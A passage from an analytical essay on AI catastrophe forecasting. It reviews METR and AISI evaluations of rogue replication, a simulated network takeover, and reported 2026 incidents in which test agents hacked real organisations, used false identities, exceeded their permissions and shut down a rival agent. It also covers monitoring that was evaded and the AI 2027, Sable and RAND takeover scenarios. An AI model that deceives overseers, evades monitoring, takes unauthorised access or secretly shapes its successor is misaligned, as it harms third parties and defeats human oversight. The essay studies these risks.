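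Because an agent needs all four abilities, its overall chance of replicating can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 90% chance of success at each of two parts of replication, 50% at the third and 10% at the fourth would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at all four. Raising the fourth alone to 90% would raise the total to 36%.

### METR's assessments in 2025 and 2026

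In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two developments it considered forerunners of an AI takeover: AI making AI research more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication. METR thought the risk of takeover was probably low if AI systems could do neither, though it mentioned sabotage inside AI companies as another possible route.

METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months. Its argument relied on "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it expected even a horizon approaching 20 hours to be too short for rogue replication. A rogue agent would have to keep working while police and fraud investigators looked for it, and agents that could write difficult software still made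 disastrous mistakes when they tried to stock a vending machine.

The same argument would be hard to make about the models of mid-2026. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The lowest is close to the worst case METR had projected for April, and the other two are far beyond 20 hours.

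METR still thought that limited capability did more than alignment to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low. It found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives more detail on its finding that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside an AI company but couldn't protect a large one. The agents were good at engineering work that is easy to check, but much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which an agent would need to survive a search.

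METR's tester inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to his private notes, and they would have caught him almost immediately if he had been a model whose reasoning they could read. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

### Taking over a simulated company network

The most striking capability result came on December 1, 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, in five hours. AISI had spent five months building the network with help from a security firm. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

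GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the simulated company's research systems in all 12 of its runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended its other run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

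Several conditions made the test easier than attacking a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords.
- AISI had turned off one set of security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
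- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. AISI disabled internet access, and it thought a larger budget or some human guidance could have improved the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up in capability, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

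Zero Energy is good evidence about one part of autonomous resource acquisition, gaining control of other people's computers. None of its tasks required a model to copy itself, earn money or keep its access once the owners started looking for it. Still, the low cost of its break-ins matters for the economics of a rogue population. At the invented price of a dollar an hour used earlier, $168 would run one agent for a week, so a successful break-in would pay for itself if it gave the agent a week of computing power. If only one attempt in 20 succeeded against real defences, each success would cost about $3,400, and the agent would need to keep its access for nearly five months to recover that.

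Tests by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found a large improvement that stopped short of the hardest targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety policy that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

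Rogue agents would also need a model that its developer can't switch off. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks downloadable models might match the Astra models' hacking abilities in 2027. That date is very uncertain, because AISI had cautioned that the earlier gap didn't predict whether downloadable models would reproduce the most recent advances.

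### Agents that exceeded their permission

Capability tests measure what agents can do when instructed, so the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what agents do unprompted.

Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on seven models, with live internet access and their misuse safeguards turned off. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a publicly used software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the incident about an hour after discovering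 it.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents from a review of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. A configuration error had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The models had been told there was no internet access, which gave them some reason to think their targets were part of the exercise. One model recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that the targets were probably real, but then rejected that conclusion. The newest model, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

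In a separate case during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and into accounts at other online services.

We can't treat 10 incidents in 122 runs and 3 in 141,006 as measures of the same tendency, because AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off their safeguards, while most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave agents no way to escape. Carlsmith's point about the billion-dollar cheque applies here, since a low incident rate among agents with no opportunity is weak evidence of what they would do with one.

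All of these agents took access that nobody had authorised, which meets part of the definition of autonomous resource acquisition. But they were apparently still trying to complete the tasks people had given them, and AISI said the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI had underestimated how persistent agents would be on nearly impossible tasks.

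An agent that persists at a task still needs someone to start it and pay for its computers, and it has no obvious use for stolen access once the task is finished. An agent with a lasting, independent foothold would keep running after the task ended and after its operators tried to stop it. In the AISI incident, some of what the agents gained outlasted them, because one agent left account details and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. But AISI had started each of those agents and was paying for its computers, and none of them survived AISI's response.

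In its June progress report, METR similarly concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permission, sometimes egregiously, but it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes one artificial scenario, an Anthropic test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

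This is only limited reassurance, because stealing computing power to finish a task requires much the same skills as stealing it to survive, and an agent with a task that lasts for years would have a reason to do both. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks like the one on the software project more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so the behaviour hasn't faded as models have improved.

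### Why METR still judged the risk low

Anthropic's own assessment of risk rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low" rather than "very low".

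Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the models were misaligned in other ways. It considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from their use inside Anthropic, where they have access to important systems.

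Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

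In November METR reached a similar verdict on automated R&D, the other forerunner of a takeover. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A risk estimate that is low mainly because models would fail can rise sharply as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model will try to gain a lasting foothold and a 0.1% chance that it will succeed if it tries. The risk of a successful attempt is 0.01%, and the chance of success has a log share of 75%. If better models raise the chance of success to 10% and are no more likely to try, the risk rises to 1%. The log share of success falls to 50%, so the chance of an attempt now contributes as much as the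 chance of success to keeping the risk low.

Zero Energy suggests how quickly this kind of reassurance can become outdated. METR's June judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on the model's limited capabilities. By December, two newer OpenAI models were solving a test that Sol had never solved, and they succeeded in every run they finished. The test had no active defenders, so METR's main doubts about agents in early 2026, which concerned their stealth and ability to withstand a determined search, may still hold.

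### Whether the 2030 question has an answer yet

The adversarial collaboration asked whether leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation. None of the METR and AISI findings described here amounts to a "yes". METR's conclusion about rogue deployments inside companies is closer to a "no" on evading deactivation, and Zero Energy didn't test any of the three abilities from start to finish.

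However, a lenient evaluator might be close to answering "yes". Agents could already handle cloud accounts in 2025. In Palisade's tests they copied themselves between weakly defended computers, and in AISI's July incident they deceived real people to achieve their goals. An evaluator who required an agent to earn its own running costs for months while someone hunted for it would still have little evidence to judge by. The question doesn't specify which standard to use, as the forecasters complained in 2023.

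The incidents don't clearly meet the criteria in the forecasters' questions about a power-seeking warning shot either. An incident counted only if the developers tried to disable or destroy the system after it sought power. AISI's decision to contain a test run wouldn't be enough, even though the agents had hacked and manipulated people.

### How far the estimates should move

A "yes" rather than a "no" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 about tenfold, and the median concerned forecaster's estimate by about two percentage points.

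Until then, the evidence of 2026 can only change how likely a "yes" seems. Let r be a forecaster's current chance of a "yes" by 2030. If nothing else has changed since 2023, the medians give

skeptic: 0.10% + r × 0.90 percentage points

concerned: 22.8% + r × 2.2 percentage points

How much r should change depends on how much more likely this evidence was if the answer will be "yes" than if it will be "no". Nobody has measured that ratio, so the table uses an invented value of 20, which would indicate strong evidence by most standards.

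| | Median skeptic | Median concerned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes", as stated in 2023 | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, implied by that chance | 0.11% | 23.3% |
| Chance of a "yes" after the new evidence | 17% | 87% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 after the new evidence | 0.25% | 24.7% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 after an actual "yes" | 1% | 25% |

The skeptic's estimate more than doubles, while the concerned forecaster's rises by less than 1.5 percentage points. The gap between them widens slightly in percentage points, because the skeptic's estimate starts so low.

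The skeptics' 1% for the finding itself was probably too low. Most of them were superforecasters from the earlier tournament, where superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, and even AISI underestimated how soon a model would solve AISI's own test. But raising that 1% could move the skeptics' p(doom) only as far as the estimates they gave for the case where the answer is "yes". For a bigger change, they would have to reconsider what happens after AI systems gain these abilities, such as whether people would remove the systems or whether the systems could do without human workers.

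The calculation also assumes that the new evidence matters only because it makes a "yes" more likely. That is probably wrong, because the evidence could also raise or lower p(doom) estimates in other ways. The July incidents are evidence about how AI agents behave, which the evaluator question leaves out, and they could worry someone who had expected capable agents to stay within their permissions. But AISI found and disclosed its incident within days, which might reassure the forecasters who thought good detection would prompt governments to act. A "yes" in 2027 would also be more alarming than one in late 2030, since it would leave less time to prepare, but the forecasters gave a single answer for both.

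We can't tell from later surveys whether forecasters have changed their views in the way they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered its questions before the July incidents and the Zero Energy result, and those questions were about mass death rather than existential catastrophe. The panel's answers give no sign of a sharp rise in concern since the 2022 tournament, but they don't show what the 2023 skeptics would say now.

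## Three scenario studies: AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares, and RAND

A p(doom) percentage doesn't show how AI systems would get from a few stolen accounts to a catastrophe. Three works from 2025 try to explain this in detail. Two each tell a story about a fictional company whose AI turns against people. For the third, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to work out how AI could kill every human. The works differ on how much AI systems would have to take without permission, and in one of the stories people willingly give them most of what they need.

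### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of AI models, each of which speeds up research on the next. In one ending, "race", AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, "slowdown", humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among Carlsmith's reviewers.

Autonomous replication comes up in the story in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team tests a model called Agent-2. The team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and pursue other goals from there. The team doesn't know how well it could keep this up after the first few weeks, or whether it would want to escape at all. The tests that METR and AISI ran in 2026 didn't establish this much about any real model. Agent-2 never tries to escape, but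 Chinese spies steal it a month later.

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which thinks about 50 times as fast as a human and has goals that conflict with the company's. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape either. Kokotajlo and colleagues think escape is possible but not the most likely way for a takeover to begin, because people would eventually notice it. A model that stays and appears trustworthy gets more responsibility and the job of designing its successor.

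AI 2027 also explains why it could be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to build a successor that shares its goals. Even if people noticed an escape, competition with China might lead them to apply only hasty fixes to the copies that remained. Copies outside the company could also act faster and more aggressively, since they would no longer need human approval.

In the race ending, AI systems gain power as follows:

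| Date in the story | What the AI systems gain | Taken or granted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity | Granted |
| October–November 2027 | Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 | Taken, by misusing the computing power OpenBrain gave it for research |
| Late 2027 | Agent-5 gets more freedom to act in business, politics and military research | Granted, partly because of misleading evidence that it is safe |
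| 2028 | AI systems direct new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year | Granted, after AI systems in America and China each warn of the other country's weapons |
| 2029 | A single system, Consensus-1, replaces the leading American and Chinese ones | Granted, under a peace deal that the two systems designed to serve themselves |
| Early 2030 | Consensus-1 expands its factories onto land where people live | Granted, by governments it already controls |

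In mid-2030 Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone, because people are in the way of its factories. Drones kill the few survivors.

Almost everything in the table is granted power, but the AI systems get much of it through deception. A bank that lends money to someone with forged accounts has authorised the loan, even though it wouldn't have if it had known about the forgery. The race ending contains very little autonomous resource acquisition if we count the robot factories as authorised in the same way, but a great deal if we count anything obtained by fraud as taken.

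The catastrophe in the race ending doesn't depend on escape, stolen money or hidden servers. It depends more on Agent-4's secret work on its successor. Without that work, Agent-5 might have obeyed OpenBrain, or it might still have become misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, whose training rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty.

Agent-4 also does not have to resist shutdown. At this point, it keeps running only because the people in charge allow it. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using it, but a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers then cut the copies off from their shared memory, catch them contradicting one another, and shut Agent-4 down.

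In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. By then officials use it for hours every day and would hate to lose it. Its position becomes secure because the people who could stop it don't want to, which is different from persistence in the sense of surviving attempts at removal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give either ending a probability, and the 6–4 votes in their scenario aren't odds. Kokotajlo estimated a 65% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and was almost certain that large-scale power-seeking would end in disempowerment. *AI 2027* shows how someone could hold that view without expecting AI systems to run on stolen servers first.

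Kokotajlo and colleagues' later revisions are mostly about timing. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a "superhuman coder", an important early milestone in the story, a year and a half later. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. These changes give people more time to prepare, but they don't change how important escape is to the story.

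In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain instead has two American rivals that are only a month behind. If a rival's system could overtake Agent-4 within weeks, waiting for people to hand over more power might be riskier, and escaping early might look better.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares place autonomous resource acquisition early in their scenario. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and sets it to work on a large set of math problems. Sable develops plans of its own, gets copies running outside Galvanic's control, and acquires money and computing power that nobody gave it. It uses these resources to influence people and prepare for a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors rely heavily on AI for medical help and to replace lost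 workers, so people give Sable much of its later power. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

The early theft matters a great deal to this plot. Without its own money and computing power, Sable would remain on machines that Galvanic and its customers control. It could still wait for promotion, as Agent-4 does, but that would change the plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, claim that the outcome doesn't depend on the route. They compare it to a human playing chess against a top program. A spectator can't predict the program's moves but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, they think a superintelligence would find some way to win, probably one that people haven't thought of.

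The chess comparison is persuasive about moves but less so about resources. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and a strong human player can beat it if given a large enough head start. An AI system confined to a company's computers starts far behind the people who control the power stations and the armies. Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner, who discusses blockades and missiles, would disagree about how large a head start people would need.

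Even if many routes lead to the same ending, all of them could require resources. A hypothetical forecaster gives an 80% chance that people will build superintelligence with something like current methods, a 98% chance that such a system would then get enough resources, and a 98% chance that it would kill everyone once it had them. Multiplied together, these give about 77%. Resource acquisition has a log share of only 8%, because the forecaster hardly doubts it. But if every route requires it and people could reliably prevent it, the whole 77% would disappear.

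The book's central claim is also conditional. *Book Review*, an online review that largely agrees with the book, states the claim as everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, though the reviewer would add "probably". Being certain of this claim wouldn't imply a p(doom) of 100%, since people might never build such a system or might build it another way. Soares's own estimate of catastrophe by 2070 was over 77%.

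Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, considers the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, what happens before the first superhuman system exists, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Resource acquisition bears mainly on the third. A convincing demonstration that AI agents can support themselves would support Yudkowsky and Soares on that question but would leave open how hard alignment is.

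Both stories also assume that people can't easily read what the AI is thinking. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book's Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of ordinary language. *AI in Context*, a video series that retold the story, changed this to make Sable more like current systems. Agent-4 reasons in a similar way to the book's Sable. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if AI systems still thought mostly in honest English at that stage, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

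This assumption matters for both theft and promotion. METR's test inside Anthropic showed that readable reasoning is an important safeguard. It could reveal a plan to rent hidden servers or a plan to gain officials' trust and betray them later.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND took the opposite approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. A physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction unless every human died.

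They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely spread.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves.
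- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Industrial gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

The team ruled out the first route, couldn't rule out the second, and considered the third a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis. But it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team didn't give a probability for any of the three routes.

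Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without humans. He thinks the attempt would fail if any were missing.

RAND's requirements set out what an AI would need to have, but not how much of it the AI would need to steal, because an AI could get control of physical systems in several ways. The Sociable describes three in the nuclear case: a government deliberately gives an AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceives the people who make them, or an AI gains unauthorised control. Only the third clearly involves an AI taking control for itself. Large-scale chemical production would require much more than a few rented servers, but an AI might get that capacity by running a company for its owners.

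Consensus-1 meets all four requirements by 2030. Humans provided most of its factories, it has deceived them for years, and its robots can maintain themselves. People are in its way, which is enough to give it the objective of killing them. The scenario differs from RAND's analysis mainly in its starting point. RAND asked what AI could do to a world that people still run, while Consensus-1 attacks after people have handed over most of that world.

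### Persistence for extinction and for disempowerment

Persistence usually means that an AI system survives people's attempts to shut it down. RAND requires the system to carry on without humans, which is often harder because nobody would be left to keep the power on. A few hidden copies on rented servers might survive a police search for years, but they would stop within days or weeks if every power station and data centre lost its staff.

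This is why the need to stay in operation is usually a bigger obstacle to extinction than to disempowerment. An AI that controls humanity can pay, deceive or threaten people into repairing its machines, but it loses those workers if it kills most of humanity. In the disease scenario, it would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to reach the survivors. The RAND team wrote that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

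Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control. The list includes long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. It doesn't include working without human maintenance, but that omission makes sense for disempowerment.

The requirement to survive without maintainers doesn't apply equally to every route to extinction. The gases in RAND's heating scenario would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep killing people after the AI had stopped running. The Sociable's account of the minimum capabilities for that scenario doesn't mention this requirement, although the general list does. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might therefore need to keep running only until it had released enough of the gases.

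In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, argues that RAND set the bar too high. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. The same fraction of today's world population would be about a million people. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else.

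This is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as an estimate of p(doom), which includes permanent disempowerment. The Dutch example is less convincing as evidence that AI could easily take control. Germany's threat was believable because its army had already invaded and its air force could bomb more cities. The example shows that taking control can require few deaths, but an AI would still need the resources to mount a comparable attack.

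The Observatory's point about time also affects how much persistence matters for extinction. In an invented example, a forecaster gives misaligned AI systems a 50% chance of gaining a foothold that people can't remove, and then a 20% chance of turning it into permanent control. The probability of disempowerment is 10%, and the foothold has a log share of 30%. For extinction, the forecaster adds a 20% chance that the systems learn to operate without human workers and a 50% chance that they then kill everyone. The probability of extinction is 1%, and gaining the foothold and learning to operate without workers have a combined log share of 50%.

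But systems in permanent control would have centuries to build robots. If that raised the chance of doing without human workers from 20% to 90%, the probability of extinction would rise to 4.5%, and the combined log share would fall to 26%. Independence from human workers therefore matters most in forecasts with an early deadline, or in those where AI systems would have to kill everyone before they had control.

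This also limits what we can learn from tests of AI agents. An agent that earns enough to pay for its servers for a year has shown some ability to persist while people run the economy, but this is almost no evidence about whether it could repair a power grid after those people had died. Progress in robotics and automated factories would be better evidence on that question, even if people had authorised every machine.

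### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which people play governments, companies or other groups in an imagined crisis. Such games could show whether AI players usually steal resources or wait for people to grant them, but the published results don't record this in a form anyone could count.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise comes closest to addressing autonomous resource acquisition, but it assumes that AI can do this instead of testing whether it can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first heard about a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer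 systems worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody played the AI, and the agents' motives remained unknown.

The exercise is more informative about removing AI agents than about how they would spread. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread that widely. They didn't know which machines they could shut down or which to disconnect first, and they wanted the government to make plans with the companies that own the machines.

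Participants also found it hard to choose a response before they knew who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if AI agents had launched it, and they couldn't easily do both. A population of rogue agents might therefore gain time because governments suspected one another.

This only slightly weakens Aschenbrenner's expectation that powerful states would quickly contain a misaligned AI. The organisers decided how far the agents had spread, and participants had two hours to discuss a problem that real governments could work on for months. Smith and colleagues designed the game to find out what officials would want to know and be able to do, and didn't offer it as a forecast.

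Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, has a longer history, and its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games played over about four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a typical game has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. These teams develop AI systems as technologies, so the usual game has no AI team whose resource acquisition anyone could track.

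The exercises behind *AI 2027* include AI players. Kokotajlo and colleagues held about 25 while writing the scenario, but they published the story without a record of each game. Accounts of individual games give only a rough idea of what can happen. In one, a cautious American government led an international pause and the humans won easily. The AI systems won easily in another game, where China was the cautious one. In a third, misaligned AI systems refused to build smarter successors because they didn't expect to be able to control those successors.

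Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because human players bring their own theories about AI. A player who has read about Sable may try to steal servers in the first turn, while one familiar with *AI 2027* may offer to help the president. To learn much from the results, organisers would need to run many games with the same starting conditions and log what each AI player gained, how, and whether anyone had approved it.

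### Whether a detailed story makes doom seem too likely

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories in place of evidence. They point out that nearly every chapter of the book begins with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that Sable's story takes up one of the three parts. Readers may conclude that the catastrophe is likely when the stories have only helped them imagine it.

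Adding details makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If the race ending in *AI 2027* depended on ten events, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have less than a 3% chance. As with Carlsmith's chain, that would be only a lower limit on p(doom), because the story leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

In the survey of AI researchers, the question that named loss of control got a higher median estimate than the general one, which is a little evidence that naming a specific cause can make a catastrophe seem more likely. But part of that gap may be chance, and a phrase in a survey is much less vivid than a book, so the gap doesn't measure how much stories change estimates.

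A common reply is that scenarios only show what is possible. This defense fits RAND's study well, because its hypothesis was that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction threat from AI, and one good description would have disproved it. The defense fits *AI 2027* less well, because Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario was their best guess, although they also call it one of many possible futures. Critics can therefore reasonably judge it as a forecast.

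Their stronger defence is that writing down every step exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. Someone who writes only "the AI then takes over" doesn't have to decide whether it escapes, whom it deceives or who builds its factories. *AI 2027* answers all three questions, and its story shows that the AI doesn't need to escape. Readers who had assumed that every takeover begins with an escape therefore have good reason to add another branch to their estimate, although the story doesn't determine that branch's probability.

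In August 2021, a co-author of AI 2027 wrote a scenario that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. It also got many things wrong. The successes suggest that detailed scenarios can be useful for predicting technology and policy, but they are weaker evidence about whether a superhuman AI would win a contest with humanity.

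A detailed story can also make doom seem too unlikely. A reader who decides that Galvanic would have noticed Sable's escape may dismiss the whole danger, even though Agent-4 in AI 2027 never needed to escape. Readers could make a similar mistake with RAND's analysis. The Observatory objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined, so finding problems with them can't rule out others.

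A commenter on the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete example of what RAND had missed. The request is fair, since an argument that relies entirely on unknown methods is almost impossible to test. But any example would be another detailed scenario with its own unlikely steps, and finding a flaw in it would show only that this particular plan might fail.

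## Catastrophe in which people hand AI its power

Much of the risk could remain even if no AI system ever stole money, rented a hidden server or survived an attempt to shut it down. In *AI 2027*, people give the AI systems most of the power that the systems later use against them. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to such voluntary transfers. Some researchers go further and argue that people could permanently lose control without any AI system trying to take it.

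### Losing control without a seizure of power

Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say they think a bigger reason is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It would disappear if AI could do the same work better and more cheaply.

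In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies grow and roast coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mostly with their wages. If AI took over most work, most wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster competitors, so each company would have a reason to hand decisions to AI even if nobody liked the overall result.

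In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. The economy could look healthy in both, because output would keep growing.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which needs its citizens less and tends to listen to them less. Automated police and armies would also weaken the threat of revolution, which even dictators have to take seriously.

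Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could sustain such an ideology however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

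Healthy institutions may not be able to correct failing ones. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them, and the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

None of this requires AI to acquire resources autonomously. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single AI system responsible and no single defining event. On that account, much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met, and better security against escaped agents would hardly help.

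Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't give it a probability.

### Whether owners would keep control

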